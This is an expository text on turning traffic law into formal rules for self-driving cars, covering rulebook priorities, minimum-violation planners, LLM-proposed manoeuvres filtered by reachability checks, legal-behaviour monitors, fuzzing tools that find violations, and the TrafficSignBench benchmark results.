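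A strict ranking has the opposite fault. The smallest difference on a higher rule outweighs any difference on the rules below it, so a path that passes the cyclist at 1.49 metres ranks below waiting for an hour. In a similar example from Halder and colleagues, a plan with violations of 3.005 on the higher rule and 100 on the lower one beats a plan with violations of 3.006 and 2, although hardly anyone would care about a difference of 0.001.

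### Who decides the order?

A rulebook doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. Under Censi and colleagues' general definition, one drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. Some drives therefore can't be compared. In their example of a car behind an obstacle, the rule against being blocked ranks highest and path length ranks lowest. Clearance and lane keeping are in between, and neither ranks above the other. Passing close to the obstacle and crossing the line to get around it are both better than stopping behind it, but the rulebook doesn't rank one way of passing above the other.

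Censi and colleagues leave such gaps on purpose. They want national or global regulation to set the priorities for safety and liability, after an informed public debate, because they think engineers should not make those choices. Manufacturers would then settle the rest. A developer can add a missing priority, merge two rules of equal rank into one, or add a new rule at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses a preference already in the rulebook.

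The proof covers only rules added at the bottom of the ranking, which limits its use for local law. A city that adds a duty to stop for school buses would presumably want it to outrank passenger comfort. If comfort is already in the shared rulebook, adding the duty above it can reverse existing preferences. The shared rulebook therefore has to stay small or leave comfort to manufacturers.

One of their experiments shows why the order of the rules needs public debate. They gave a planner false input showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was driving at 9.5 m/s and could brake at only 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When collisions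 for which the car was at fault ranked above other collisions, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, which meant a faster impact but one for which the car was not to blame.

nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules at the time. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They regard only the place of human safety at the top as settled. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, in *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, a review of the field, likewise found no consensus on how, and how far, self-driving cars should follow such prioritised rules.

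Researchers have used people's judgements to test or learn rule priorities. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a project that crowdsourced judgements on 92 traffic scenarios and compared a rulebook with models learned from data, such as decision trees and logistic regression. Another project learned weights from preferences between pairs of trajectories. A rulebook could match most answers in such a test and still contradict a large minority, so a regulator would also need to know how far people agree with one another. People also need to understand the rules they are debating, but Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on whether people can interpret formulas in signal temporal logic.

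A ranking can also be used to judge a drive afterwards. In a method described by Mehdipour and colleagues, a drive fails if another possible drive would have violated only lower-ranked rules. Squeezing past the cyclist would fail because the car could have crossed the line instead. A drive that violates a rule can still pass if no such alternative existed.

### Turning a ranking into one number

Choosing among three paths is easy, but a real planner has a continuous range of steering and braking to choose from. Halder and colleagues write each rule in signal temporal logic and use its robustness, the measure of how far a drive meets or breaks it, to calculate a cost:

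```
c_i = max(0, −robustness of rule i)
```

The planner searches for the trajectory whose list of costs (c_1, c_2, ..., c_N) comes first in lexicographic order. The trajectory must start from the car's current state, follow a model of how the car moves, and stay within steering and acceleration limits.

The usual method handles one rule at a time. It finds the lowest possible cost for the first rule, holds that cost fixed, then minimises the cost for the second, and so on. Twelve rules take twelve rounds of optimisation, and each round adds another constraint.

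Halder and colleagues combine the costs into a single number instead. They first divide each cost into steps, so that small differences disappear. In their example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in lane third. A collision has one step, progress has six and lane keeping has three. The computer then stores each cost in its own group of binary digits, with the most important rule on the left. In ordinary arithmetic, this means multiplying the collision cost by 32 and the progress cost by 4:

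| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass without returning, with the most progress | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay behind the vehicle | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hit the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

This is still a weighted sum, but violations of lower rules can't add up to as much as one violation of a higher rule. The worst lane violation adds 3, less than one step of the progress cost. The worst lane and progress violations together add 27, less than one collision. Such weights exist only because each cost has a limited number of steps.

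The steps also change some choices. The trajectory with the most progress would win under the exact costs, but its advantage falls within one step, so the planner rejects it for its worse lane keeping. Halder and colleagues present this partly as a benefit, since exceeding a speed limit by 1 km/h is hardly worse than exceeding it by 0.5 km/h. Setting the steps is also a value judgement, because it determines which differences matter.

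Standard robustness records only the worst moment, so it also had to be changed to include how long the violation will continue. In one test with a measure that counted time alone, the car left the road to make way for an ambulance and didn't come back.

### Searching for the best trajectory

The planner searches by trial and error. It starts with a sequence of steering and acceleration commands, makes random variations of it, simulates where each would take the car, and calculates the total cost of each. It then moves the original sequence towards the lower-cost variations and repeats the process with smaller changes. In the traffic tests, each plan took 20 rounds, with 1,000 variations in the first and 100 in the last, or about 11,000 simulated trajectories in total. The planner keeps the lowest-cost trajectory it has simulated.

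With a finite number of attempts, the search can miss the best plan. Halder and colleagues measured how far it fell short on 10,000 simple problems for which they could calculate the optimum. The total cost of the planner's answer was on average 0.26 per cent above the optimum, compared with 4.13 per cent for an earlier version of the search.

The traffic tests used twelve ranked rules. From highest to lowest priority, these concern the car's physical limits, collisions, making way for ambulances, minimum distance from obstacles, safe following distance, staying in lane, giving way at junctions, speed limits, traffic flow, comfort, and the schedule.

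In one scenario, the car has to turn left at a busy junction while an ambulance approaches from behind. The car moves right to let it pass, returns to its lane, and starts to cross when no vehicle with priority is coming. An impatient driver then cuts in, and the car brakes hard and follows the other vehicle. Halder and colleagues call this behaviour reasonable.

Parts of the ranking are harder to defend. Staying in lane outranks giving way, so a car that had to choose would take another driver's right of way rather than touch a lane line, as long as it expected no collision. Under the twelve rules, a car behind a broken-down vehicle should wait indefinitely, because lane keeping ranks sixth and keeping to schedule ranks last. In the smaller example with three rules, progress ranks above lane keeping, so the car moves again.

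The collision rule in these tests has a single step, so a light bump and a crash at full speed count equally. If every option involved a collision, the planner would choose among them using the lower rules, none of which measures the force of the impact. Halder and colleagues note that the rule could have more steps. Censi and colleagues' energy measure would be one way to define them.

On 1,750 simulated scenarios from the CommonRoad collection, the new planner took an average of 0.38 seconds per plan. The rule-by-rule method took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3 per cent of scenarios. When both methods found a solution, the quality was nearly identical. The failures may partly result from how Halder and colleagues set up the comparison. They used the same random search for both methods and discarded every sample that missed an objective value fixed in an earlier round, so a different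 solver might fail less often.

They also compared their search with five others, all minimising the same total. Their search did at least as well as plain random sampling in 93.1 per cent of scenarios, and at least as well as Frenetix, the strongest competitor, in 74.2 per cent.

The planner is not yet fast enough to run in real time. It makes a new plan every 0.2 seconds of simulated time, but calculating each plan on a workstation processor takes almost twice as long. It plans only 3 seconds ahead. Halder and colleagues have so far tested it in simulation and intend to test it on the road.

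### Removing unlawful options first

A planner can also discard unlawful options before it chooses. In *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), a language model proposes manoeuvres and a separate program checks them. The model receives a written description of the scene and returns three pairs of actions, ranked from best to worst. Each pair combines one of four actions along the road (keep speed, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with one of three across it (stay in lane, move left or move right).

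The system translates each pair into temporal logic. Accelerating in the current lane, for example, becomes:

```
G( acceleration > 0.2 m/s² ) ∧ G( in_lane(ego, current_lane) )
```

It then adds three German traffic rules, on safe distance, unnecessary braking and speed limits, and joins everything with "and". Next, the program uses *reachability analysis* to calculate, for each moment up to a time limit, the set of all positions and speeds the car could have without breaking the formula or touching the space where other vehicles might be. If the set becomes empty, the car cannot carry out the manoeuvre within the rules, and the program rejects it. The program sends the first pair that passes to the controller or to a trajectory planner, which then searches only inside the calculated sets.

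Lin and colleagues call the accepted actions provably safe, which is slightly too strong. Calculating the exact set is generally infeasible, so the program calculates a somewhat larger one, using a simplified model of the car that can do everything the real car can and more. If the larger set is empty, the manoeuvre can't work, but even if it isn't, there is a small chance that it contains no trajectory the real car can follow, and the trajectory planner will then fail to find one.

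In one urban scenario, the car is approaching traffic lights at 7.7 m/s and the instruction is "drive faster". The first suggestion from the language model, GPT-4o, is to accelerate into the right lane. The set for that manoeuvre becomes empty after 2.4 seconds because of a vehicle ahead. The second suggestion, moving right at the same speed, also fails. The third, slowing down in the current lane, passes as long as the check leaves out the traffic rules.

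With the traffic rules included, the third suggestion also fails. The car is too close to the vehicle in front and could restore the safe distance only by braking hard, which the rule on unnecessary braking forbids. A rulebook would resolve this conflict by ranking the safe-distance rule above the braking rule. SANDRA has no ranking, so it finds no lawful action and brings the car to a standstill. Its formula counts abrupt braking as justified only during such an emergency manoeuvre, so the car may brake hard only after SANDRA has found no lawful action.

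### What the filter achieved

Lin and colleagues tested the proposals on 800 recorded urban scenes. At least one of GPT-4o's three suggestions passed the safety check in 99.8 per cent of cases. The check left out the traffic rules because many of the recorded human drivers broke them. It also used the other vehicles' recorded movements, which a car on the road can't know in advance.

They then let the system drive in a motorway simulator and compared it with DiLu, an earlier system in which a language model decides with the help of remembered driving experience. The table gives the results for the most difficult setting, four lanes of dense traffic, with 30 runs per row and 30 steps per run:

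| System | Runs without a collision | Steps with no collision or rule violation | Steps in fail-safe mode | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 8.0 of 30 | – | 94.8 m |
| SANDRA, likely movements | 73.3% | 10.9 of 30 | 6.8% | 93.7 m |
| SANDRA, likely movements and traffic rules | 96.7% | 19.9 of 30 | 25.0% | 68.4 m |
| SANDRA, all movements | 100% | 14.1 of 30 | 7.4% | 88.6 m |
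| SANDRA, all movements and traffic rules | 100% | 20.9 of 30 | 26.9% | 70.1 m |

"Likely movements" means the program predicts one path for each vehicle. "All movements" means it keeps clear of every position a vehicle could reach within its assumed limits. Only the versions that considered all movements avoided collisions in all three traffic settings. In the lightest traffic, 83.3 per cent of runs with the simplest version of SANDRA were free of collisions, compared with 93.3 per cent for DiLu.

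With the traffic rules added to the check, the car obeyed them more often but drove much more slowly. It spent about a quarter of its time in emergency braking and covered about a fifth less distance, and it still broke at least one rule in nearly a third of the steps. Lin and colleagues attribute the frequent braking partly to the simulator, which often starts the car too close to the vehicle ahead. Still, the filter's assurance applies only to the actions it allows, and it allowed none in about a quarter of the steps.

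The language model was also the slowest part of the system. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average, during which a car at 7.7 m/s travels 43 metres. A small model on a local computer took 0.67 seconds, and checking the suggestions took 0.033 seconds. Checking all twelve combinations without a language model was faster than waiting for either model's answer. The language model therefore contributes a preference among manoeuvres, and a short fixed list of preferences might work nearly as well.

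### When nothing lawful is left

No task is impossible under a rulebook. Censi and colleagues want the car to pick the least bad outcome even if all of them are terrible, whereas a filter that removes rule-breaking options can reject every one.

SANDRA therefore calculates, in parallel with its other work, a fail-safe trajectory that takes the car to a state where it can safely remain indefinitely, such as a standstill or following another vehicle under a cruise control that has been proved correct. The motorway simulator has no emergency manoeuvres, so Lin and colleagues used strong braking instead. When the program had predicted only the likely movements, braking sometimes didn't help because the car had already run out of safe actions.

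Halder and colleagues propose a longer sequence. An ordinary planner first tries to keep every rule. If it fails, a *trajectory repair* program may change the trajectory that breaks a rule, which can avoid planning a new one from scratch. If no lawful repair exists, the minimum-violation planner chooses which rules to break, and a separate authority, human or automatic, decides whether to approve the result. If the authority refuses, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. Lin and colleagues also suggest trajectory repair to reduce SANDRA's emergency braking, but they tested neither repair nor a relaxed set of rules.

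All these guarantees depend on what other drivers do. Halder and colleagues' planner assumes that everyone keeps their current speed, so it guarantees no collision only if nobody brakes or accelerates. SANDRA's stronger version allows for many more movements, but it looks only 1.6 seconds ahead in the motorway tests, and its long-term guarantee holds only if other people obey the traffic rules the model assumes. This version checks for collisions against all possible movements, but it checks the car's own compliance only against likely ones. It can therefore choose a manoeuvre that would avoid a collision if another car suddenly swerved, but would then break a traffic rule.

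They also depend on perception. Both programs take the positions of other road users as given, so a pedestrian the sensors miss doesn't reduce the set of safe positions. Mehdipour and colleagues describe two partial remedies. A planner can treat every unseen area as if it contained a stationary obstacle, or it can use a logic that requires a condition to hold with a certain probability, such as 99 per cent. The second remedy needs trustworthy probabilities. Manas and colleagues point to conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a set of possible labels for an object and guarantees how often the set includes the true label. A planner could then treat an object as a cyclist whenever "cyclist" is in the set.

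### Teaching the rules to a learned planner

Developers can also use the rules in training. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a system that turns temporal-logic rules into scores for reinforcement learning, and others that build such rules into networks that predict vehicles' paths. A rule that is one of several terms in training has a weight, so the problem with the cyclist comes back. The network can learn to accept a little less clearance to shorten a delay, and nobody can tell afterwards how much clearance it will give up for a given reduction in delay.

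Training with logical rules has improved perception. Manas and colleagues report that Stoian and colleagues penalised a network for logically inconsistent answers, which improved its average precision in detecting objects by up to 3.95 per cent when only a fifth of the training data had labels. This makes the input to a rule checker more reliable, but it doesn't show that a planner trained this way obeys traffic law.

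Lin and colleagues labelled recorded human driving with the same logical formulas that define SANDRA's manoeuvres, then trained two language models on the labelled data. After training, both models' first suggestions passed the safety check more than 99 per cent of the time. The check again left out the traffic rules, however, and the driver stayed in lane in about 98 per cent of the recorded scenes, so the models may mostly have learned to do the same. Adding the three traffic rules to GPT-4o's instructions, without further training, made safe suggestions only slightly more common. Lin and colleagues left the rules out of the standard instructions and relied on the checker to enforce them.

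Censi and colleagues would let a car learn some of the rules in its rulebook, such as how much room drivers in a city usually leave around obstacles. They argue that this can't compromise safety, even if the training data is malicious, because the rules that protect people always rank above the learned ones. The argument holds only if those higher rules are enough to keep people safe on their own. If the top rule forbids only collisions, a car trained among impatient drivers could learn to pass a cyclist at 30 centimetres without breaking that rule.

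## How often do driving systems break the rules when they are tested?

Engineers test rule-following in three main ways, and the percentages they report mean different things:

- *Replaying recorded traffic.* A program checks recordings of real vehicles, usually with human drivers, against formal rules. The result is a violation rate for ordinary driving on those roads.
- *Searching a simulator.* A program keeps changing the traffic and weather around a simulated car until the car breaks a rule. The result is a list of rules that the car breaks in at least one situation.
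- *Closed-loop benchmarks.* A planner drives through a fixed set of simulated scenes, in which its own actions affect what happens next, and a program scores each drive. The result is the share of scenes that it passes.

### Human drivers in the recordings

When Maierhofer and colleagues checked German motorway traffic against eight formal rules, most of the violations involved distance and speed:

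| Rule | Vehicles that broke it |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 37.1% |
| Speed limits | 22.1% |
| Unnecessary braking | 5.1% |
| Driving faster than traffic to the left | 0.8% |
| Impeding traffic | 0.2% |
| At least one of the eight | 63.4% |

The five separate rates add up to 65.3 per cent, only slightly more than the share of vehicles that broke at least one rule. So fewer than 2 per cent of vehicles can have broken more than one rule, and the tailgaters and speeders were almost entirely different drivers. This makes some sense, because a driver close behind another car can't go much faster than that car.

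The rates also depend on how the researchers count. A vehicle fails if it breaks a rule at any moment, so longer recordings would produce more failures. Esterle and colleagues' much lower figure for unsafe distances in German traffic, 8 per cent, is a share of time rather than of vehicles. Neither count reflects how serious a violation is. A truck with a limit of 80 km/h fails the speed rule at 81 km/h, just as a car does when driving 50 km/h too fast.

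Maierhofer and colleagues also checked simulated vehicles that behaved randomly at junctions. About 18 per cent broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. That figure reflects the simulator's settings and the strictness of the stop-line rule, so it is weak evidence of how drivers behave.

### Monitoring a car's legal behaviour

*Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor for Chinese traffic law that can run inside a car. The researchers divided the 25 articles on driving behaviour into 93 smaller rules and chose six representative ones to test.

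Each rule has a trigger and a judgement. For the ban on driving along a lane line, the trigger is that the car's outline overlaps the line, and the judgement is that the overlap has lasted no more than 6 seconds. The monitor checks a rule only while its trigger holds, which helps it finish a check in about 1.3 milliseconds.

Maierhofer and colleagues set many of their thresholds by hand. Yu and colleagues instead fit theirs to how people drive, using two principles: there should be no crashes, and the car shouldn't force others to change their behaviour. The law says, for example, that a driver changing lanes must not impede vehicles in the new lane. Yu and colleagues count the driver behind as impeded if that driver brakes harder than 0.7 m/s² or drifts unusually far from the middle of the lane. They then looked for the distance that best separates lane changes that impede someone from those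 that don't:

```
minimum distance (m) = 13.6 − 3.4 · Δv
```

Here Δv is the car's speed minus the speed of the vehicle behind it in the new lane, in m/s. A car that is 5 m/s slower than that vehicle needs a gap of 30.6 metres. The formula applies when Δv is between −10.7 and 4 m/s. Below that range the minimum gap stays at 50 metres, and above it the minimum is zero. For left turns across oncoming traffic, the same approach gave a minimum time gap of 3.4 seconds.

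Neither threshold cleanly separates violations from non-violations, because some drivers brake early and others hardly react. In 767 lane changes, the distance threshold produced 160 false alarms and missed 8 violations. In 341 left turns, the time threshold produced 9 false alarms and missed 42 violations. Yu and colleagues argue that a monitor for government enforcement should especially avoid false alarms, so the lane-change threshold is a strange choice.

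They ran the monitor on drone recordings of four congested Chinese motorways and four city junctions:

| Violation | Share of monitored cases | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 95.1% | 18,953 |
| Following distance | 84.5% | 18,261 |
| Unlawful lane change | 19.3% | 3,729 |
| More than 6 seconds on a lane line | 4.0% | 4,181 |
| Running a red light | 4.2% | 12,994 |
| Stopping on the line at a red light | 3.6% | 12,994 |
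| Running a yellow light | 1.7% | 12,994 |
| Turning left in front of oncoming traffic | 1.9% | 5,467 |

The two highest rates come largely from congestion. On a motorway with two lanes in each direction, Chinese law sets a minimum speed of 100 km/h for the left lane, unless a sign gives a different limit, and requires a gap of at least 50 metres to the vehicle ahead. One recorded vehicle was driving at 55.5 km/h with a gap of 19.7 metres, and speeding up to the legal minimum would have closed that gap within seconds. The German formula against impeding traffic exempts a car behind a slow vehicle, and almost nobody broke it. The Chinese minimum-speed rule has no such exception, which probably explains much of the difference, though the German roads were also less congested.

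The 4 per cent figure for driving on lane lines is low partly because Yu and colleagues set the time limit at 6 seconds. They chose that limit because 99 per cent of the complete lane changes in the same recordings took less time. The red-light figure may be too high, because the printed formula has no exception for right turns, which Chinese law allows on red if the car doesn't hinder anyone.

Yu and colleagues also installed the monitor in a self-driving commercial vehicle and staged three violations on a test motorway. The monitor detected all three. But it gets its information from the vehicle's own driving system, so if that system fails to detect a pedestrian, the monitor can't report that the vehicle failed to give way.

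### LawBreaker

Recordings contain only the situations that happened to arise. *Fuzzing*, a software testing method, creates new ones by giving a program many varied inputs until something goes wrong. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) used fuzzing to test Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, against Chinese traffic law. Earlier tools mostly searched for collisions, so they would not have flagged a car that ran red lights without hitting anything.

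LawBreaker first turns a law into a list of ways to break it. In simplified form, its rule for yellow lights has two parts. A car already at the stop line must move on within two time steps, and a car a little way before the line must stop within three:

```
G( yellow ∧ at_line ⟹ F_[0,2] moving )
G( yellow ∧ before_line ⟹ F_[0,3] stopped )
```

An "if-then" statement fails only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. The program uses this to derive one target for each part:

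```
F( yellow ∧ at_line ∧ G_[0,2] ¬moving )
F( yellow ∧ before_line ∧ G_[0,3] ¬stopped )
```

A car meets the first target if it hesitates on the line, after which it may cross on red, and the second if it hurries through the light. Sun and colleagues derived 82 such targets from the laws they tested.

The program then uses robustness to measure how close a drive came to each target. For a speed limit of 80 km/h, the target is for the car to exceed 80, and the robustness is its top speed minus 80. A drive with a top speed of 78 scores −2, and one with a top speed of 60 scores −20. Neither breaks the limit, but the program is more likely to keep the first scenario and vary it. The program can change the positions, speeds and types of other vehicles and pedestrians, as well as the weather and time of day. Each run starts with 20 random scenarios and produces 20 more generations of 20 scenarios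 each, or 420 simulated drives in total.

Apollo 6.0 broke 14 of the 24 laws tested, and Apollo 5.0 broke 12. The car also had an accident in 96 test cases with version 6.0 and 77 with version 5.0. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to a deep-learning model in version 6.0, which drove more aggressively than the fully hand-programmed version 5.0. The cars rushed yellow lights, drove fast in heavy rain and fog, and misjudged the distance to a bus while overtaking. One car kept driving in loops and never reached its destination.

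Some of these violations depend on how the researchers wrote the formula. Chinese law allows vehicles to go on green, but LawBreaker's formula requires them to start moving within two time steps if nobody with priority is in the way. In AOPL's terms, the formula turns a permission into an obligation. A car that waits longer at a green light therefore violates the formula, although the quoted article doesn't forbid waiting.

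The search also did only slightly better than random scenario generation, which suggests that many of Apollo's faults were easy to find. Across six combinations of scenario and Apollo version, the search reached an average of 16 to 25 of the 82 targets per run, while random generation reached 15 to 24.

Sun and colleagues could write 57 of the 60 relevant rules in their language but could test only 24. The simulator lacked features such as railway crossings and arrow-shaped traffic lights, and they could test none of the 12 motorway rules. They also gave Apollo the true positions of obstacles because its perception software was still in development. The violations therefore did not result from errors in locating obstacles.

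### What later tools have found

Apollo 5.0 and 6.0 date from 2019 and 2020. Newer tools find more kinds of violation than LawBreaker. *ROMAN* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to rate how dangerous each violation is and concentrates on the most dangerous. In the simulator CARLA, ROMAN produced violations of all 81 clauses of Chinese traffic law under test. At junctions of two-way roads, LawBreaker missed 8 of these clauses and another tool, ABLE, missed 3. About 18 per cent of the violations ROMAN produced were high-risk, compared with under 2 per cent of LawBreaker's.

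Language models can also help write the targets. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) uses one to convert traffic laws into constraints on a scenario. The resulting tool, SLaFE, made Apollo commit all ten types of violation in the test. VioHawk triggered nine, and the other tools triggered at most three.

*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents EVITA, a tool that tests self-driving cars as they interact with one another. In tests of the Apollo driving system, EVITA found more speeding and traffic-light violations than an earlier tool, DoppelTest, and slightly more stop-sign violations. This comparison used a single urban map because the study's motorway and suburban maps had no traffic lights or signs.

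These scores mainly measure how well the tools find violations. A better search finds more violations by the same car, so ROMAN's 81 out of 81 doesn't mean that cars have become less lawful since LawBreaker's 14 out of 24.

*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) used its monitor to compare 20 driving systems in a Chinese national competition, where they drove on real roads among virtual traffic. More than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as ambulances, oncoming traffic at junctions without lights, and pedestrians on crossings. The paper suggests that many systems represent an ambulance as a physical object like any other, without its legal priority. Seventeen of the 20 systems (85 per cent) made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, such as crossing a double yellow line. Both figures count any system that committed the violation at least once, regardless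 of how often.

### TrafficSignBench

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark for 34 traffic signs. The researchers started from Russian traffic rules, which follow the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, and kept signs that impose a definite duty and appear on Moscow's streets. Most of the signs have equivalents in other countries, ranging from 84 per cent in France to 100 per cent in Turkey.

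Some signs only end a restriction or repeat another sign's meaning, so the 34 signs produce 29 types of scenario in four groups:

| Group | Types | What the car has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 6 | Give way at junctions, roundabouts and crossings |
| Speed | 4 | Keep to maximum and minimum speeds |
| Obstacles | 8 | Go around obstacles, avoid blocked roads and reserved lanes |
| Routing | 11 | Obey no-entry signs, turn bans, mandatory directions and one-way streets |

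Smirnova and colleagues build each scene so that the car has to make a decision. Signs placed at random would seldom matter, because the car might already be driving below the limit or reach an empty junction. In priority scenes, a convoy on the main road starts moving just as the car approaches. In many routing scenes, two roads lead to the destination, and a sign prohibits the shorter one. Some pedestrians arrive at a crossing late, when the car might already have classified it as clear.

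The road layouts come from real maps of Moscow, and the traffic density and starting speeds come from recorded driving. The benchmark has 29,000 scenes, with 100 maps per type and 10 variants of each map, and 5,800 of the scenes are for testing. A checker for each sign records any violation during the drive. The main score is the share of drives in which the car obeys the sign under test and reaches its destination.

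Smirnova and colleagues tested 17 planners, starting with eight ordinary ones. IDM is a formula for following the car ahead, and four of the eight are variants of it with different settings. PPO and CaRL learned to drive by reinforcement learning, and PlanT-2 by imitating expert driving. The researchers then added explicit sign rules to each of the eight, such as hard braking before a stop line. They also trained a further version of PlanT-2 on successful drives by these rule-following planners. All figures are percentages except the driving score, which is a general measure of driving quality:

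| Planner | Driving score | Reached destination | Overall sign score | Priority | Speed | Obstacles | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 35.7 | 66.4 | 7.2 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Four IDM variants | 27.1–28.0 | 51.0–52.3 | 8.8–9.0 | 17.4–18.6 | 32.0–34.6 | 1.8–2.3 | 0.0 |
| PPO | 35.6 | 67.9 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 17.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| CaRL | 39.6 | 73.7 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
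| PlanT-2 | 28.6 | 56.1 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 29.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| PlanT-2, trained on signs | 74.2 | 74.8 | 72.3 | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.8 | 58.4 |
| IDM with rules | 78.2 | 79.2 | 76.9 | 81.2 | 94.8 | 88.3 | 59.7 |
| Four IDM variants with rules | 65.3–65.7 | 65.9–66.2 | 64.3–64.8 | 68.2–69.2 | 86.2–87.8 | 76.9–79.6 | 44.3–45.3 |
| PPO with rules | 78.7 | 79.6 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 94.4 | 86.9 | 64.4 |
| CaRL with rules | 80.9 | 81.3 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 95.2 | 87.9 | 68.5 |
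| PlanT-2 with rules | 69.2 | 70.7 | 67.3 | 82.6 | 98.0 | 79.6 | 38.8 |

### Why good driving scores hide broken rules

Among the eight ordinary planners, CaRL has the highest driving score and the lowest sign score. It reached its destination in 73.7 per cent of drives, but it both arrived and obeyed the sign in only 2.9 per cent, so in about 71 per cent it arrived after breaking the rule under test. CaRL's training rewarded it for completing routes, and driving past a no-entry sign onto a shorter road is a quick and often collision-free way to complete one.

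The driving score seems to reflect some of these violations. With the sign rules added, CaRL's score doubled, while its destination rate rose by less than 8 points. But because the score combines progress with penalties, a planner that breaks rules to reach its destination can still score higher than one that obeys more signs and arrives less often. Across the eight ordinary planners and the specially trained one, driving score and sign score had a rank correlation of −0.20. Planners with fewer collisions generally had better sign scores, but not in the routing scenes, where a car can drive the wrong way down an empty street without hitting anything.

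The ordinary planners also had no explicit access to the sign rules. Their low scores therefore show that general driving skill doesn't produce lawful behaviour, which is a weaker finding than showing that planners break rules they have been given. In a further test that supports this reading, Smirnova and colleagues hid the signs' meaning from the specially trained PlanT-2, and its sign score fell from 72.8 to 15.4 per cent on a sample of 580 scenes. It still obeyed the crosswalk sign every time in this sample, presumably because it still had data on the pedestrians and road markings.

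Once a planner has been trained on the signs, it mostly fails for other reasons. Over all 5,800 test scenes, the trained PlanT-2 broke the sign rule in 3.4 per cent of drives. In another 24.7 per cent, it obeyed the sign but crashed, left the road or otherwise didn't arrive. The 3.4 per cent may be too low, because the same planner broke the sign rule in 9.7 per cent of drives in the smaller sample. The difference seems too large to be chance, and the paper doesn't explain it.

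The benchmark gives planners the signs as data, so dirty or hidden signs don't affect them. Each scene mainly tests one sign, and rules that have no sign don't count towards the sign score. A planner could get full marks and still follow other cars too closely, as long as it didn't crash. Other tests also miss any rule that nobody has formalised.

### From test scores to violations per mile

The simulator scores cannot be converted directly into violations per mile, because the researchers decide how often each situation occurs. Suppose a car ignores 40 per cent of the no-entry signs on its shortest route. With the same benchmark score, it would commit one violation per 1,250 miles in a city where it meets such a sign every 500 miles, and one per 125 miles in a city where it meets one every 50 miles.

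A search tool's results are even harder to convert, because the tool keeps searching for scenarios in which the car is about to fail. Adding scenarios doesn't solve the problem either. Labzhaniia and colleagues point out that even a large library of them can't cover every way traffic might develop from a given scene.

The Chinese motorway recordings of ordinary traffic cover about 6,540 km of driving and contain 718 lane changes that the monitor classed as unlawful, or roughly one every 9 km. Researchers would need comparable recordings of self-driving cars in everyday traffic to calculate the same rate for them.

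## What in traffic law resists being written as rules?

All the tests in the previous section started from rules that someone had already made precise. Tummala's first rule, that the car must always obey traffic laws, isn't precise enough for a program to carry out, because traffic law often leaves the decision at a given moment to the driver, a police officer or a court.

Traffic law is still easier to write as rules than most law. Strangers have to coordinate at speed, so traffic codes mostly state what to do in a concrete situation and rarely mention anyone's state of mind. They are also shorter and more stable than tax or benefits law. Most of the difficulty is in a few places, and more careful drafting can resolve some of it.

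### Terms without a fixed meaning

California forbids driving so slowly as to block "the normal and reasonable movement of traffic", with exceptions such as when safety requires the low speed. Police there once stopped a self-driving Google car doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a long queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph on such roads for safety reasons.

A first attempt at a formula is easy:

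```
G( impedes_traffic(ego) ⟹ low_speed_necessary(ego) )
```

It also can't be used until someone defines the two predicates. Maierhofer and colleagues' definition for German motorways counts a car as impeding traffic if it drives at least 54 km/h slower than it could. The Google car was about 18 km/h below the limit, so it would not have counted as impeding traffic. On a 35 mph road, a car would have to slow to about 2 km/h to count. The definition was never meant for such roads, and a number that suits one road can't replace "reasonable" on another.

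A developer can sometimes avoid having to define a vague legal term by leaving a margin. In Dutch law, a yellow light means stop unless the car is so close that stopping is "not reasonably possible". The car could stop whenever braking at 5 m/s² would be enough, which takes about 19 metres from 50 km/h, plus the reaction distance. That is harder than people usually brake for a light, so the car would rarely drive through when a court would have expected it to stop.

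The margin works because stopping at a yellow light doesn't break the rule. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act offers no such safe option, because it forbids both behaviour that causes or may cause danger and behaviour by which "the road traffic is or may be impeded". A car that slows down to avoid causing danger risks impeding traffic, as the Google car did in California. Someone has to judge how much delay a given reduction in danger is worth.

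### Exceptions that nobody can list

Another Dutch article tells drivers to "keep to the right as much as possible". It has exceptions for motorway traffic jams and roundabouts, and an official can order a driver into another lane. A program needs the list to be complete ("iff" means "if and only if"):

```
must_keep_right  if   on_public_road and not exception
exception        iff  motorway_jam or near_roundabout
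                      or official_says_otherwise or ...
```

A program cannot execute the three dots, and if the rule's author deletes them, the car treats every unlisted situation as ordinary. The word "normally" in AOPL, the toy city's policy language, makes it easier to add an exception later, but the author still has to think of it.

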